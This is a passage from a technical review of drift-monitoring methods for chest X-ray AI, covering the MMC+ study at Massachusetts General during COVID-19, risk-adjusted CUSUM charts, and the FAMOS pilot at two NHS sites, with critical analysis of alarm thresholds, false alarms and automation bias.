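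The published weights and normal values show how far each signal would have to move to bring MMC+ to 10 if the others stayed normal.

| Signal | Normal distance | Distance needed to reach 10 alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image appearance | 0.088 | 0.157 |
| Model output | 0.0065 | 0.030 |
| Patient sex | 0.0014 | 0.49 |
| Bits stored per pixel | 0.0060 | 1.03 |
| View position | 0.0074 | 53 |

A rise of less than 80% in the image appearance measure would be enough to trigger an alarm alone. Bits per pixel and view position cannot do so because the Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1. Changing the view position split from 80/20 to 60/40 would add 0.03 to the score, and a complete switch to views absent from the reference set would add only 0.2. Patient sex could trigger an alarm alone only if over 99% of the patients in a window were of one sex.

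But several fields can change together. If the hospital replaced all its X-ray machines with another manufacturer's, the manufacturer and model fields would add about 13, enough to trigger the alarm even with no contribution from the images. If it replaced a third of them, the same two fields would add about 6, and the alarm would depend on whether the embedding or the AI model's scores also changed.

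## MMC+ on two years of chest X-rays at Massachusetts General Hospital

CheXstray's tests used simulated drift, so the resulting link between score and accuracy was partly a product of the simulation. For MMC+, Merkow and colleagues replayed two years of real X-rays from one hospital, from the summer before COVID-19 to the summer of 2021. They wanted to know whether the score would rise when the pandemic arrived, and whether a low score means that the model's accuracy is stable. If a low score does mean stable accuracy, a hospital could audit the model only when the score is high.

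### The X-rays, the model and the labels

The researchers searched the hospital's radiology database for all adult chest X-ray studies from 1 July 2019 to 1 July 2021 under two exam codes, one for a single view and one for a front and side pair. They found 90,713 studies and retrieved 90,581, from 60,062 patients. Unlike the Trillium researchers, they did not restrict the data to the most common machines, so the data are close to what a deployed model would have received.

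| Period | Dates | Images | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | July to September 2019 | 12,478 | Training the monitored model |
| Reference | October to December 2019 | 14,936 | Reference set for MMC+ |
| Monitoring | January 2020 to June 2021 | 78,181 | Simulated new scans |

The monitored model was again a DenseNet-121 pretrained on everyday photographs. The researchers then trained it on frontal views to score nine findings.

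The ground truth came from the radiologists' reports. Qwen1.5-72B, an open language model from Alibaba, was given a few labelled examples and then labelled each report with the findings it mentioned. Dorfner, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Open-Source There Yet?*, had tested the model on 500 reports from the same hospital and the same two years. Two medical students labelled those reports by hand, and a radiologist settled their disagreements. Over all findings together, the model's F1 score was 0.965. It scored 1 on collapsed lungs, 0.98 on fluid around the lungs, 0.91 on cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), 0.87 on pneumonia and 0.73 on "pleural other", which covers abnormalities of the lung lining other than fluid or air.

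Merkow and colleagues dropped five labels because the language model extracted them inconsistently. Their selection does not quite match the published scores, since they dropped enlargement of the middle of the chest, on which Qwen had scored 0.96, but kept "pleural other". The test also pooled reports from both years, so it does not show whether the labels were as accurate in April 2020, when radiologists were describing a new disease, as they had been the previous autumn.

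### What changed in March 2020

The study uses 10 March 2020 as the start of the drift. On that day the governor declared a state of emergency, according to the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Order of the Commissioner of Public Health*. The hospital's patient population changed a great deal after that.

| Share of images | Reference quarter | Monitoring period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From inpatients | 14.4% | 27.8% |
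| From portable machines | 27.8% | 51.4% |
| Showing support devices, such as tubes and lines | 24.4% | 32.9% |
| Showing oedema | 10.6% | 15.4% |
| Showing fluid around the lungs | 16.7% | 21.4% |
| Showing pneumonia | 13.8% | 16.9% |
| Showing cardiomegaly | 13.7% | 13.3% |

The right-hand column averages data from 18 months, including the ten weeks before the emergency, so the change in spring 2020 was probably larger than it appears here.

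MMC+ was steady at first and rose rapidly in mid-March. Its three components (image appearance, model output and metadata) followed the same pattern. The score then fluctuated but stayed high until the data ended. Merkow and colleagues take this as a sign that the X-rays never returned to their original state.

### The alarm came about 27 days after the emergency began

To count false alarms and misses, the researchers treated every 30-day window ending on or after 10 March 2020 as drifted and every earlier one as normal. A stride of one day gave 713 windows, 479 drifted and 234 normal. At the threshold of 10, MMC+ missed 27 of the drifted windows.

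The miss rate was only 6%, or 27 of 479 windows, but it reflects a delay almost as long as the 30-day window. The score stayed high once it had risen, so the misses must be the 27 windows that ended between 10 March and 5 April. The alarm therefore went off on about 6 April, when 28 of the window's 30 days already fell after the declaration. At the monitoring period's average of about 143 images a day, the model would have read some 3,900 images before the alarm.

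The miss rate also depends on when the data end. If they had ended on 30 June 2020, there would have been 113 drifted windows and the same 27 misses, a miss rate of 24%. Each further month of high scores lowers the miss rate, although the hospital would have received the same alarm on the same day, so the delay in days is more useful.

Counting the delay from 10 March may not be right, because the governor's declaration that day did not immediately change the X-rays, and the first few windows after it contained only a handful of scans from the emergency. *Trends in cancer imaging by indication, care setting, and hospital type* (Zattra, Fraga and colleagues, 2021), a study led by radiologists at Massachusetts General, places the first peak of COVID-19 at the hospital and three affiliated ones between 15 March and 2 May. Counted from 15 March, the delay was 22 days, so nearly half of the 49-day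 peak had passed before the alarm.

The alarm threshold probably caused part of the delay. For a hospital that accepts false alarms in 5% of windows, Cantelli's inequality gives a threshold of 4.4 instead of 10. If the score had climbed steadily from 0 on 10 March to 10 on 6 April, the lower threshold would have triggered the alarm after 12 days instead of 27.

Merkow and colleagues also counted errors at higher thresholds, 11.7 and 19.3, which by Cantelli's inequality limit the false-alarm rate to about 0.7% and 0.3%. Raising the threshold can never make an alarm come earlier, so its only possible benefit is fewer false alarms. But a threshold of 10 had already produced no false alarms in the windows that ended between 1 January and 9 March 2020, so a higher one could not improve the results on the new scans. A threshold below 10 would have been more informative.

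### One event, not 713 tests

The 713 windows are far from independent because each shares 29 of its 30 days with the next. The two years of data contain only about 24 separate 30-day periods and a single large change, so the study shows that MMC+ detected one event.

The 234 normal windows are weaker evidence about false alarms than they appear, because they must include the months that the researchers used for training and reference. The 713 windows, counted back one day at a time from 1 July 2021, reach to about 20 July 2019.

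| Normal windows ending in | Number | Value as a test of false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The training quarter | 73 | Some, although the model had trained on these images |
| The reference quarter | 92 | Almost none |
| 1 January to 9 March 2020 | 69 | Real, but only 40 contain nothing but new scans |

The reference quarter is close to worthless here because the score's normal mean and standard deviation come from those same scans. Of the 92 windows ending in that quarter, 63 lie completely inside it. No number in a set of 63 can be more than 7.9 standard deviations above the set's mean, so these windows could not have reached a threshold of 10, whatever the scans looked like.

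That leaves the 69 days from 1 January to 9 March as the only test on new scans, and they amount to just over two separate windows. Two windows without an alarm are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 10% or even 20%. The summer of 2019 adds about three more windows, but it comes before the reference quarter, whereas a hospital would monitor scans taken after it. None of this covers an ordinary flu season after deployment, a new scanner or a change in software.

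Merkow and his co-authors acknowledge that they did not test the method in a period with little COVID-19. They expect the results to hold for other conditions because COVID-19 produces the same cloudy patches and fluid on chest X-rays as many other illnesses, and because the nine findings cover a broad range of abnormalities. This is reasonable for the findings, but it leaves open whether the method would detect other kinds of drift. The pandemic changed the patients, machines, views and wards all at once. A monitor that needed 27 days to flag a change of that size may take much longer to flag a smaller one, or never flag it.

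### Does a low score mean stable accuracy?

For each finding, the researchers calculated the AUROC in every 30-day window of the reference quarter and took the mean and standard deviation. They called a later AUROC normal if it stayed within three standard deviations of that mean. They then compared windows whose MMC+ was below 10 with the rest.

| Finding | AUROC in normal range, MMC+ below 10 | AUROC in normal range, MMC+ of 10 or more |
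| --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiomegaly | 71.1% | 4.9% |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed areas of lung tissue) | 90.7% | 38.5% |
| Pleural other | 97.9% | 48.7% |
| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% |
| Oedema | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Support devices | 100% | 83.6% |
| Pleural effusion | 100% | 88.5% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 100% | 100% |

Averaged over the nine findings, the AUROC was in its normal range in 91% of the 97 windows below the threshold and 56% of the 452 windows at or above it. High scores went with less predictable accuracy, most clearly for cardiomegaly and lung opacity. There was no difference for pneumothorax, probably because it is rare (350 images in the whole reference quarter) and its AUROC already varied so widely that almost any later value would count as normal.

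Merkow and colleagues conclude that a high MMC+ is "a sensitive but not specific indicator of performance shifts". The score is usually high when accuracy is out of range, but high scores also often occur while accuracy is within range.

The table supports the second half of that conclusion. Pleural effusion was in range in 497 windows, and the alarm was on during 400 of them.

The first half is harder to judge. Oedema was out of range in 101 windows, and the alarm was on in 86 of those, a sensitivity of 85%. But the alarm was on in 82% of all windows, because it never switched off after 6 April. An alarm that was on at random 82% of the time would have done almost as well. Sensitivity was 94% for cardiomegaly and 96% for pneumonia. Those figures are better than 82%, but they still depend on accuracy and score having changed once, in the same spring. Any quantity that jumped in March 2020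 and stayed up, such as the number of staff wearing masks, would look like a sensitive indicator by this test.

A low score is also less reassuring than the conclusion implies. If AUROC varied as it had in the reference quarter and followed a bell curve, about 99.7% of windows would fall within three standard deviations. For cardiomegaly, only 69 of the 97 windows without an alert (71%) did, so AUROC was out of range in the other 28. Only 27 of the 97 windows ended after the emergency began, so at least one of those 28 must have come before the pandemic. Many probably did, since the first windows after 10 March held very few pandemic scans.

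If any of those 28 windows fell after 10 March, the model had already become worse at finding enlarged hearts while MMC+ was still below its threshold. If any fell earlier, the AUROC range was too narrow. It is plausible that the range was too narrow, because the standard deviation comes from 63 overlapping windows in a single autumn, which is too little data to show how much AUROC varies over a year. In that case, some of the out-of-range results above the threshold would also have occurred without drift, and the narrow range would explain part of the contrast between the two columns.

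The problem is larger for a hospital that relies on all nine findings. Cardiomegaly was out of range in 28 of the 97 silent windows, lung opacity in 17, oedema in 15, atelectasis and pneumonia in nine each, and "pleural other" in two. Because these windows may overlap, the number with at least one finding out of range is between 28 and 80. A hospital that skipped its audits whenever the score was below 10 would have missed these. Badea and colleagues warn of a similar mistake with monitors that track only a model's outputs, because the outputs can stay almost unchanged under a shift that later causes failures in a subgroup of patients.

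Performance can go out of range by improving as well as by getting worse. Performance on lung opacity improved from May 2020, and atelectasis and pneumonia improved slightly, while cardiomegaly fell sharply and stayed low. "Pleural other" rose at first and dipped around June. Someone who opened an audit on 6 April would have had to check each finding separately to learn that only some needed attention.

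Merkow and colleagues present MMC+ as a cheaper alternative to measuring performance continuously, but the way they obtained these AUROCs weakens that argument. A language model labelled more than 90,000 reports, and Dorfner and colleagues point out that open models of this kind can run inside a hospital's own network without a fee per report. For findings that radiologists routinely mention, the hospital could therefore plot the AUROC directly, waiting only for signed reports instead of a manual review. The labels would be imperfect, like any taken from reports, but monitoring these nine findings directly would have been cheap. The case for MMC+ is stronger for tools whose answers never appear in a report.

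### Front-to-back views and enlarged hearts

The most useful clue about the cause of a change came from the metadata. In most chest X-rays of people who can stand, the beam passes from back to front. For patients in bed, staff usually take the image from front to back (anteroposterior, or AP) with a portable machine. The heart looks larger in AP views because it is further from the detector.

At the start of the study, fewer than 20% of the images were AP views. From around June 2020, the share rose to more than 40%, and the AUROC for cardiomegaly declined notably. The proportion of images showing cardiomegaly hardly changed, from 13.7% to 13.3%, so a change in prevalence cannot explain the decline.

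The timing fits less well, because the researchers date the change in cardiomegaly AUROC from mid-March but the shift in view position to around June. AP views may have kept the AUROC low through the following year, but something else must have contributed in the spring. Sicker patients with tubes, poor positioning and shallow breathing are obvious candidates. The ground-truth labels are another, because a radiologist who distrusts the heart size on an AP view may word the report more cautiously, and Qwen then converts that wording into a yes or no label.

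The view-position field may also be unreliable. In the reference quarter, 27.8% of images came from portable machines, which nearly always take AP views, yet fewer than 20% of images were labeled AP. Some portable images apparently had a missing or wrong entry. If staff or a software update corrected this in June 2020, part of the jump would be a change in record-keeping. Calculating the AUROC separately for AP and back-to-front images, and for portable and fixed machines, would show how much of the decline view position and machine type each account for.

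MMC+ barely uses this clue because view position has such a small weight. The clue helps only if someone looks at the individual fields after something else has triggered the alarm.

### Windows of 15, 30 and 45 days

Merkow and colleagues compared windows of 15, 30 and 45 days and chose 30 as a compromise between a long delay and a noisy score.

| Window | Images at 143 a day | Days until 93% of the window is new |
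| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 days | 2,100 | 14 |
| 30 days | 4,300 | 28 |
| 45 days | 6,400 | 42 |

The last column is a rough guide because it uses only the share of new days in the 30-day window on 6 April, when the alarm went off. A window's distance from the reference set also depends on how different the new scans are, and the X-rays kept changing through March and April as more patients arrived. If the pandemic was still building up, a 15-day window would have raised the alarm less than two weeks earlier.

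Halving the window also makes an average over it about 1.4 times as variable. MMC+ can subtract the average effect of chance but not the variation around it.

The reference set is too small for long windows. The reference quarter had about 162 images a day, so a 45-day window taken from it holds about 7,300 images and leaves 7,600 for comparison. To estimate chance variation, MMC+ draws two random sets of 7,300 from those 7,600. The two sets would share about 96% of their images, so the distance between them would be close to zero. With a window of more than 46 days, MMC+ could not run, because fewer images would be left than it has to draw. A hospital that wants 45-day windows therefore needs a reference period of well over three months.

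### The emergency room and an ambulatory operating room

A hospital-wide score mixes scans from very different places, so Merkow and colleagues also calculated MMC+ separately for individual points of care and show the results for two.

In the emergency room, the score jumped at the start of the pandemic and followed the hospital-wide pattern. The second location was an operating room in the centre for ambulatory care, which treats patients who go home the same day. The score's uncertainty range there widened in the spring as the number of X-rays fell, and then there was no data for 50 days. When the data resumed, the score showed no lasting drift.

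State policy probably caused the gap. *Nonessential, Elective Invasive Procedures in Hospitals and Ambulatory Surgical Centers* (Kelley, 2020) instructed hospitals on 15 March to postpone such procedures until 31 May. An update, *Urgent Elective Invasive Procedures during Reopening Phase 1* (Kelley, Lavery and Zachos, 2020), let hospitals resume urgent ones from 18 May if they met safety standards. Zattra and colleagues report that the hospital resumed non-urgent imaging on 3 May, 49 days after 15 March. This closely matches the 50-day gap, though the operating room may have followed its own timetable.

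In the operating room, a monitor that reported only a single line, without an uncertainty range, would not have shown whether the scans had changed or there were hardly any scans.

Monitoring each location separately also helps to find the cause. The share of images from inpatients almost doubled, which could have raised the hospital-wide score even if the X-rays within each location had stayed the same. In that case, each location's own score would have stayed flat. The emergency room's score changed, so the scans there had changed as well, and staff could start their review there and skip the operating room.

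Monitoring each location separately produces more alarms and smaller samples. If a hospital monitors ten locations and accepts a false alarm in 1% of windows at each, a false alarm could occur somewhere on up to 10% of days. Each location also needs enough reference scans of its own, which a small operating room may take a year or more to collect.

### The comparison with p-values

To show the advantage of tracking a distance instead of a p-value, Merkow and colleagues also ran the kind of test that Kore and colleagues had used at Trillium. They joined each image's MedImageInsight embedding to the model's nine scores and calculated an MMD p-value for every window. The p-value jumped above and below 0.05 and was hard to interpret, whereas MMC+ gave a smooth curve with one clear rise.

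The researchers blame the sample size, since with thousands of images even a trivial difference can push the p-value below 0.05. This is a good argument against plotting p-values, but the comparison does not show that MMC+ detects drift better. MMD² is itself a measure of distance, so the researchers could have standardised it against the reference quarter, like the components of MMC+, and plotted it directly. Its curve might have looked just as smooth.

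The two alarm limits are also not equivalent. A p-value limit of 0.05 accepts five times as many false alarms as the threshold of 10 is meant to allow, so the p-value monitor was bound to raise more alarms. A fair test would set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate on ordinary data and then compare how soon each raised an alarm after 10 March.

### Recalibration in January 2021

From 6 April 2020 to the end of the data, 452 days later, the score never fell below 10, so the alarm stayed on and could not signal a new problem. If a scanner had broken in November 2020, the score might have gone from one high value to another, and nobody would have had a reason to look.

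Merkow and colleagues propose recalibration for this situation. Once the data have settled into a new normal, a hospital audits the model, fixes any problems, and chooses a new reference set from the audited period. It then recalculates the normal values and the weights from that set. They recalibrated on 1 January 2021, with October to December 2020 as the new reference quarter, and the score returned to its acceptable range. At the hospital's average rate, that quarter would hold about 13,000 images, all of which need labels to measure the model's accuracy and set the metadata weights.

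Recalibration changes the reference data but not the model, so it can't restore the model's stability, although the researchers write that it does. The study included no audit or repair between April and December 2020. The AUROC for cardiomegaly was in its original range in only 22 of the 452 windows with a high score, so the model was almost certainly still worse at finding enlarged hearts during most or all of the new reference quarter. From then on, a low score meant that the scans resembled those of a period in which the model performed worse than at deployment.

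If a hospital recalibrates before it has measured accuracy and decided that the new level is acceptable, it may therefore silence a valid alarm. It would also be sensible to keep calculating the score against the original reference set and plot both curves together. The new curve would show the next change, and the old one would show how far the scans still are from those on which the hospital first approved the model.

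## Two NHS trusts: control charts updated with every scan

MMC+ raised its pandemic alarm about 27 days after the emergency began, partly because a 30-day detection window fills slowly with new scans. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) control chart needs no window. It keeps one running total, updates it after every scan and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Factories used control charts first, and hospitals later adopted them to monitor surgical results. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a carefully designed chart keeps false alarms below a chosen rate while minimising the delay in detecting important changes.

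### One running total for each finding

Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend a risk-adjusted CUSUM for monitoring deaths after operations. A hospital can use the same chart for an AI model by counting positive outputs instead of deaths. For scan t, let p_t be the expected probability that the model reports the finding, given the patient's age and sex. Let R be the increase in the odds that the hospital wants to catch, with 2 a common choice. The running total X starts at 0 and changes with each scan:

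X_t = max(0, X_{t−1} + m_t), where

m_t = log( R / (1 − p_t + R p_t) ) if the output is positive, and

m_t = log( 1 / (1 − p_t + R p_t) ) if it is negative.

Each step compares two explanations of the same output, one in which the odds have risen R-fold and one in which they have not. A positive output raises the total because it fits the first explanation better, and a negative output lowers it.

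Suppose R = 2 and the model normally reports a finding in 10% of patients (p = 0.1). A positive output adds 0.60 to the total and a negative one subtracts 0.095. While nothing changes, the average step is −0.026, and the total keeps falling back to zero. If the odds double, the model reports the finding in 18% of patients and the average step becomes +0.031. The total then reaches a limit of 4 after about 130 scans, or slightly sooner because it can't go below zero. A hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a day would get the alarm within a day. By the end of that day, the share of positives in a 30-day window would have risen only from 10% to 10.3%.

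The risk adjustment changes the size of the steps from patient to patient.

| Expected probability | Step for a positive output | Step for a negative output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | +0.67 | −0.02 |
| 10% | +0.60 | −0.10 |
| 40% | +0.36 | −0.34 |

A calcified aorta adds much more to the chart's total in a 25-year-old, where it is unexpected, than in an 85-year-old. An influx of older patients should therefore not trigger an alarm by itself, as long as the expected probabilities are right. The hospital runs a second chart with R = 0.5 to catch a fall in positive outputs. This chart is slower, taking about 270 scans at p = 0.1 to reach a limit of 4 after the odds halve.

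### Choosing the limit

Steiner and Woodall judge a chart by its average run length, the average number of patients before an alarm. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a change. For an event with a 10% probability, a limit of 3.4 gives a false alarm about once in 1,300 patients. That rate may suit a surgeon, but a department with 200 chest X-rays a day would get a false alarm every six or seven days if it monitored just one finding.

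As the limit rises, the time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to the limit. By a standard approximation, a limit of about 7.3 would reduce false alarms to one a year at 200 scans a day. Detecting a doubling of the odds would then take about 240 scans, compared with about 110 at a limit of 3.4.

The chart takes longer to detect a change when the finding is rare. If the probability of a finding is 1%, a limit of 1.7 gives the same 1,300 patients between false alarms, but the chart takes about 450 scans to reach it after the odds double. The right limit also depends on the patients. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* tested more than 100,000 scenarios and found that false alarms depend mainly on the average risk and how it changes, and come sooner when the average risk is higher. *Statistical process monitoring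 to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* proposes simulating the chart for each hospital's own volume and mix of cases, then picking the limit that gives an acceptable probability of a false alarm.

The floor at zero stops a surgeon's earlier good results from delaying the detection of a later run of deaths. A simpler chart adds up expected minus observed deaths with no floor, and its limits widen as patients accumulate. A good first year moves the line on that chart away from the limit for excess deaths, so it takes more deaths to reach it later. Steiner and Woodall compared the two charts on a simulated surgeon with six deaths in a row just before patient 100. At patient 100, the chart with the floor was above its limit in every simulation, and the chart without it was past its limit in 32%.

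### Cumulative sums over image features

A hospital can also apply a cumulative sum to the images themselves. Researchers at the FDA and two universities tried this in simulations, which Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, describe. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the software measures how closely the list points in the same direction as the average list from the training images (cosine similarity). It then averages the similarities for each day. If x_i is the average on day i and μ₀ is the normal value, the chart for a fall in similarity is

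S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + μ₀ − x_i − k).

The allowance k, often half a standard deviation σ, absorbs small daily fluctuations. The alarm limit for S is usually 4σ. In an invented example, the daily similarity normally averages 0.90 with σ = 0.01, so k is 0.005 and the limit is 0.04. If the average drops to 0.885 and stays there, S grows by about 0.01 a day and passes the limit on the fifth day. The more familiar three-sigma chart, which raises an alarm when a single day falls outside 0.87 to 0.93, would take about 15 days on average, because the new average is only 1.5σ below normal.

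The simulations lasted 60 days with 100 images a day. In the CT test, images in the wrong plane made up 0–1% of the stream in the first month and 3–5% in the second. The cumulative sum raised an alarm two days after the change. The three-sigma chart did so on day 34 but gave no alarm on most later days. In the chest X-ray test, other kinds of scan rose from 0–1% to 2–4% of the stream. The journal article gives no delay for the cumulative sum in this test, but the earlier preprint, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), gives one day in the text and two in a table, both for k = 0.5. The delays probably depend on which images the simulation drew, so it is safer to say only that the alarm came within a few days.

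Most of these targets were easy to detect. For the CT test, the researchers trained the network on labelled examples of both right and wrong planes, so it had already learned the difference it had to detect. An autoencoder trained without those labels caught only 1.4% of the wrong images when each image was judged separately. CheXstray also relies on an autoencoder, but this result may not apply to it because these CT images were only 28 × 28 pixels.

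The third test, with children's X-rays in a stream of adult ones, was harder and more realistic. For single images, the method had a sensitivity of 85.4% and a specificity of 85.1%, so on a day with 100 adult images it would wrongly flag about 15. If four of the 100 were children's, it would flag about 18. That increase is smaller than the normal day-to-day variation, so checking each day separately fails. After ten days there would be about 28 extra flags, against chance variation of about 11, which a running total can detect.

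The cumulative sum detected the children quickly but raised false alarms in the first month. Zamzmi and colleagues suggest that the wide age range was partly responsible, because teenagers' X-rays can look like adults'. That would explain missed children better than false alarms in a month with almost no children. The other suggestion in their preprint, that a larger k might have prevented the false alarms but lengthened the delay, is more convincing. All the timing was simulated, and they say that real drift may be more complex.

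### FAMOS at Leeds and Glasgow

The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) monitors commercial AI products with risk-adjusted charts. Newton's Tree, a London company, built it as part of a platform on which hospitals run AI from different vendors. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on chest X-rays from two anonymous NHS sites. The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), had included FAMOS in a trial programme, and its *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* names the sites as Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust and NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, which is formally a health board. The MHRA report also identifies the products as chest X-ray tools from Qure.ai and Annalise. The reader results show that Leeds is site 1 and Glasgow is site 2.

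"Federated" means that each hospital processes its own scans and shares only summary figures. The dashboard showed results an average of 20 seconds after a scan entered the platform. It tracks whether the images look unusual, whether the AI's outputs have changed, and how often staff agree with the AI.

The study was a simulation on old scans, all from before September 2024. The researchers sampled the scans by sex, age (under 60 or not), inpatient status, view, season and visible artefacts, aiming for 400 in each group. One scan could count towards several groups. Leeds supplied 898 X-rays and Glasgow 564, together about half of the roughly 3,000 patients that MHRA reports were planned. If the target applied to each site, Glasgow must have missed it for at least one group in every pair, such as men and women, because 564 scans cannot include 400 of each. Because of this sampling, the scans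 were not an ordinary hospital stream, so the study can't show how often the charts would raise an alarm in routine use.

### An outlier rule that always finds outliers

FAMOS checks the images with RAD-DINO, a pretrained Microsoft network. According to *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024), RAD-DINO learned from 838,000 medical images without any text, unlike the encoder in MMC+. Principal component analysis compresses the embedding RAD-DINO produces for each image into the independent directions in which the images vary most. Luis and colleagues kept 27 components, which covered 88% of the variation.

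Hotelling's T² measures how far a scan is from the average scan across all components at once:

T² = (z − z̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − z̄).

Here z is the scan's list of 27 component scores, z̄ is the average list and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the scores vary and how they vary together. With standardised, uncorrelated components, T² is the sum of the 27 squared scores. A scan one standard deviation from average on every component has a T² of 27, and so does a scan 5.2 standard deviations away on one component and average on the rest.

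The researchers set the alarm limit from the data:

1. Draw 898 scans at random from the 898 Leeds scans, with replacement.
2. Compute T² for each and note the 90th percentile, the value that 10% of them exceed.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Use the 95th percentile of the 1,000 results as the limit.

The limit came out at 53.3, and 78 of the 898 scans (8.7%) exceeded it. This percentage is almost useless as a measure of X-ray quality, because the procedure practically fixes it in advance. The 90th percentile varies by about one percentage point in rank between draws, so step 4 puts the limit near the 92nd percentile of the original scans. The rule should therefore flag about 75 of any 898 scans, whatever their quality.

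Setting the limit from the data was reasonable. If the component scores had been normally distributed, only about two scans would have exceeded 53.3, so the textbook formula would have given a much lower limit and far more flags. But the 8.7% should not be read as a finding.

Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the 78 scans the rule flagged had real quality problems, though their breakdown covers only 66 of them (85%). Of these, 43 showed poor positioning, 16 an implant or medical device and 12 an artefact, with some scans in more than one category. They call most of these problems modifiable, but this does not apply to implants such as pacemakers. They also do not compare the flagged scans with the 820 that the rule did not flag. Such problems may have been common among those scans too, because the sampling deliberately included many scans with artefacts.

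The rule flags unusual scans rather than drift. It computes the average and the limit from the same scans it checks, so if a new scanner had changed half of the images, those images would have influenced both. A hospital could fix this by freezing the average, the covariance matrix and the limit after a reference period, then tracking the share of later scans above the limit. Because each scan is either above the limit or not, the risk-adjusted chart would also work here, with p = 0.087.

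A single average would also work poorly for Glasgow. MHRA describes four distinct clusters in the Glasgow images, which probably arise because the images came from four hospitals. The average of four clusters can fall in a gap where there are no scans, and the smallest hospital's ordinary X-rays may then be furthest from that average.

### Four drift signals and an unknown number of charts

The researchers monitored the AI's outputs with two risk-adjusted charts for every finding of each product, one to detect a doubling of the odds and one to detect a halving. They calculated the expected probabilities from age and sex, using a logistic regression fitted to the baseline scans. They set each chart's limit by simulating 5,000 runs without drift and choosing the value that gave a false alarm in about 5% of them.

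Four charts crossed their limits at Leeds. The first vendor's product reported diffuse upper airspace opacity more often than expected, and aortic arch calcification and an unfolded aorta less often. The second vendor's product reported mediastinal masses (in the middle of the chest) more often than expected. Luis and colleagues take the small number of signals as evidence that the method gives clear triggers without overwhelming staff with alerts.

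But the four signals could all be chance. Each chart had a 5% probability of a false alarm, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of charts. If the two products had 40 findings between them, there would have been 80 charts, and about four false alarms would be expected. A total of 40 is plausible, because products that report something as specific as an unfolded aorta probably have long lists of findings.

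Real drift is also possible, but it would have had to come from changes in the scans, because neither vendor updated its model during the study. The charts adjust only for age and sex, so a run of sicker inpatients could raise the rate of airspace opacity without any fault in the AI. The two aortic findings tend to occur in the same patients, so they may be one signal counted twice.

Another possible cause is the baseline. If the model's true rate for a rare finding is 2%, a baseline of 300 scans would include six positives on average, but about one time in seven it would include three or fewer. The expected probability would then be 1% or less, and the model's normal rate would appear on the chart as at least a doubling of the odds. The simulated limits do not protect against this if the simulations assume the expected probabilities are correct, as is usual.

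The researchers report no cause for any of the signals and, unlike the developers of CheXstray and the Trillium researchers, did not simulate a drift of known size. The study therefore shows that the charts can be run, but not how quickly they detect a change or how many changes they miss.

The 5% limit would also be too loose for permanent use. If it applies to a run of about 900 scans, each chart would raise a false alarm about every 17,500 scans, or every three months at 200 scans a day. With 80 charts, staff would get nearly one false alarm a day.

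All of this comes from Leeds, because the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days and the researchers did not extract Glasgow's in time. The loss is serious because investigating an alarm requires data from before and after the change, and slow drift may take months to become visible. Luis and colleagues recommend longer retention and automatic extraction.

### Do readers agree with the AI too easily?

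The third part of FAMOS tracks how often radiologists accept the AI's answers, because a rising rate may be caused by automation bias. Four readers at each site, two for each product, reviewed 180 X-rays over ten sessions in three months. For each scan, they saw the AI's findings and clicked "accept" or "reject". Accepting meant agreeing with every finding, so a product that lists more findings will tend to get more rejections.

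At Leeds, agreement started at about 72% and showed no trend. At Glasgow, the log-odds of agreement rose by 0.074 per session (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.137). That increase takes agreement from the reported 70% to about 83% by the tenth session.

The Glasgow trend comes from only four readers. The regression allowed each reader a different starting level but fitted one common slope, so one reader could produce much of the trend. The individual charts suggest something like this happened, since Reader 2's agreement climbed towards the upper limit while Reader 3's fell and the other two showed no sustained change. None of the eight readers crossed a limit.

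The two Glasgow analyses are also hard to reconcile. If agreement had risen from 70% to 83%, readers would have accepted about 77% of the outputs on average. The charts measured each reader against 70%, so each of the four lines should have climbed by about 13 points over the 180 scans, but only one climbed clearly. One possible explanation is that 70% was the average over all ten sessions rather than the starting level. Agreement would then have risen from about 62% to 76%, a similar increase.

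The charts were a poor choice for detecting automation bias, which would probably develop late, as readers get used to the AI. The researchers used a resetting chart for the AI's outputs, but for each reader they added up the deviations from the baseline and drew curved limits that widen over time. Steiner and Woodall advise against relying on this design for alarms because it detects late changes badly.

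Even a clear rise in agreement would not show whether the readers had become careless or had correctly learned to trust the AI. Luis and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the trend as a reason to investigate. Every X-ray in the study came with a radiologist's original report, so they could have checked whether readers increasingly accepted the AI's answer on scans where the report contradicted it. That would be a warning sign, while a rise in agreement on other scans might just mean that readers had stopped rejecting correct answers.

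Other descriptions of the same pilot are less careful than the FAMOS paper, whose wording the evidence supports. MHRA's report first says the Glasgow trend may suggest susceptibility to automation bias, but a later chapter refers to a pattern of over-reliance that the pilot "identified". *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds*, a Newton's Tree page on the Leeds trust's website, states that one site showed higher automation bias, with clinicians accepting outputs without enough scrutiny. The page's writer, Haris Shuaib, is the chief executive of Newton's Tree and the last author of the FAMOS paper.

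It is also unclear why the sites differed. MHRA reports that Leeds used three reporting radiographers with more than ten years' experience and one trainee, who worked between 9am and 5pm. Glasgow used four trainees, who fitted the sessions around irregular hours, including night shifts. Experience and fatigue both differed between the sites, so the study cannot separate their effects.

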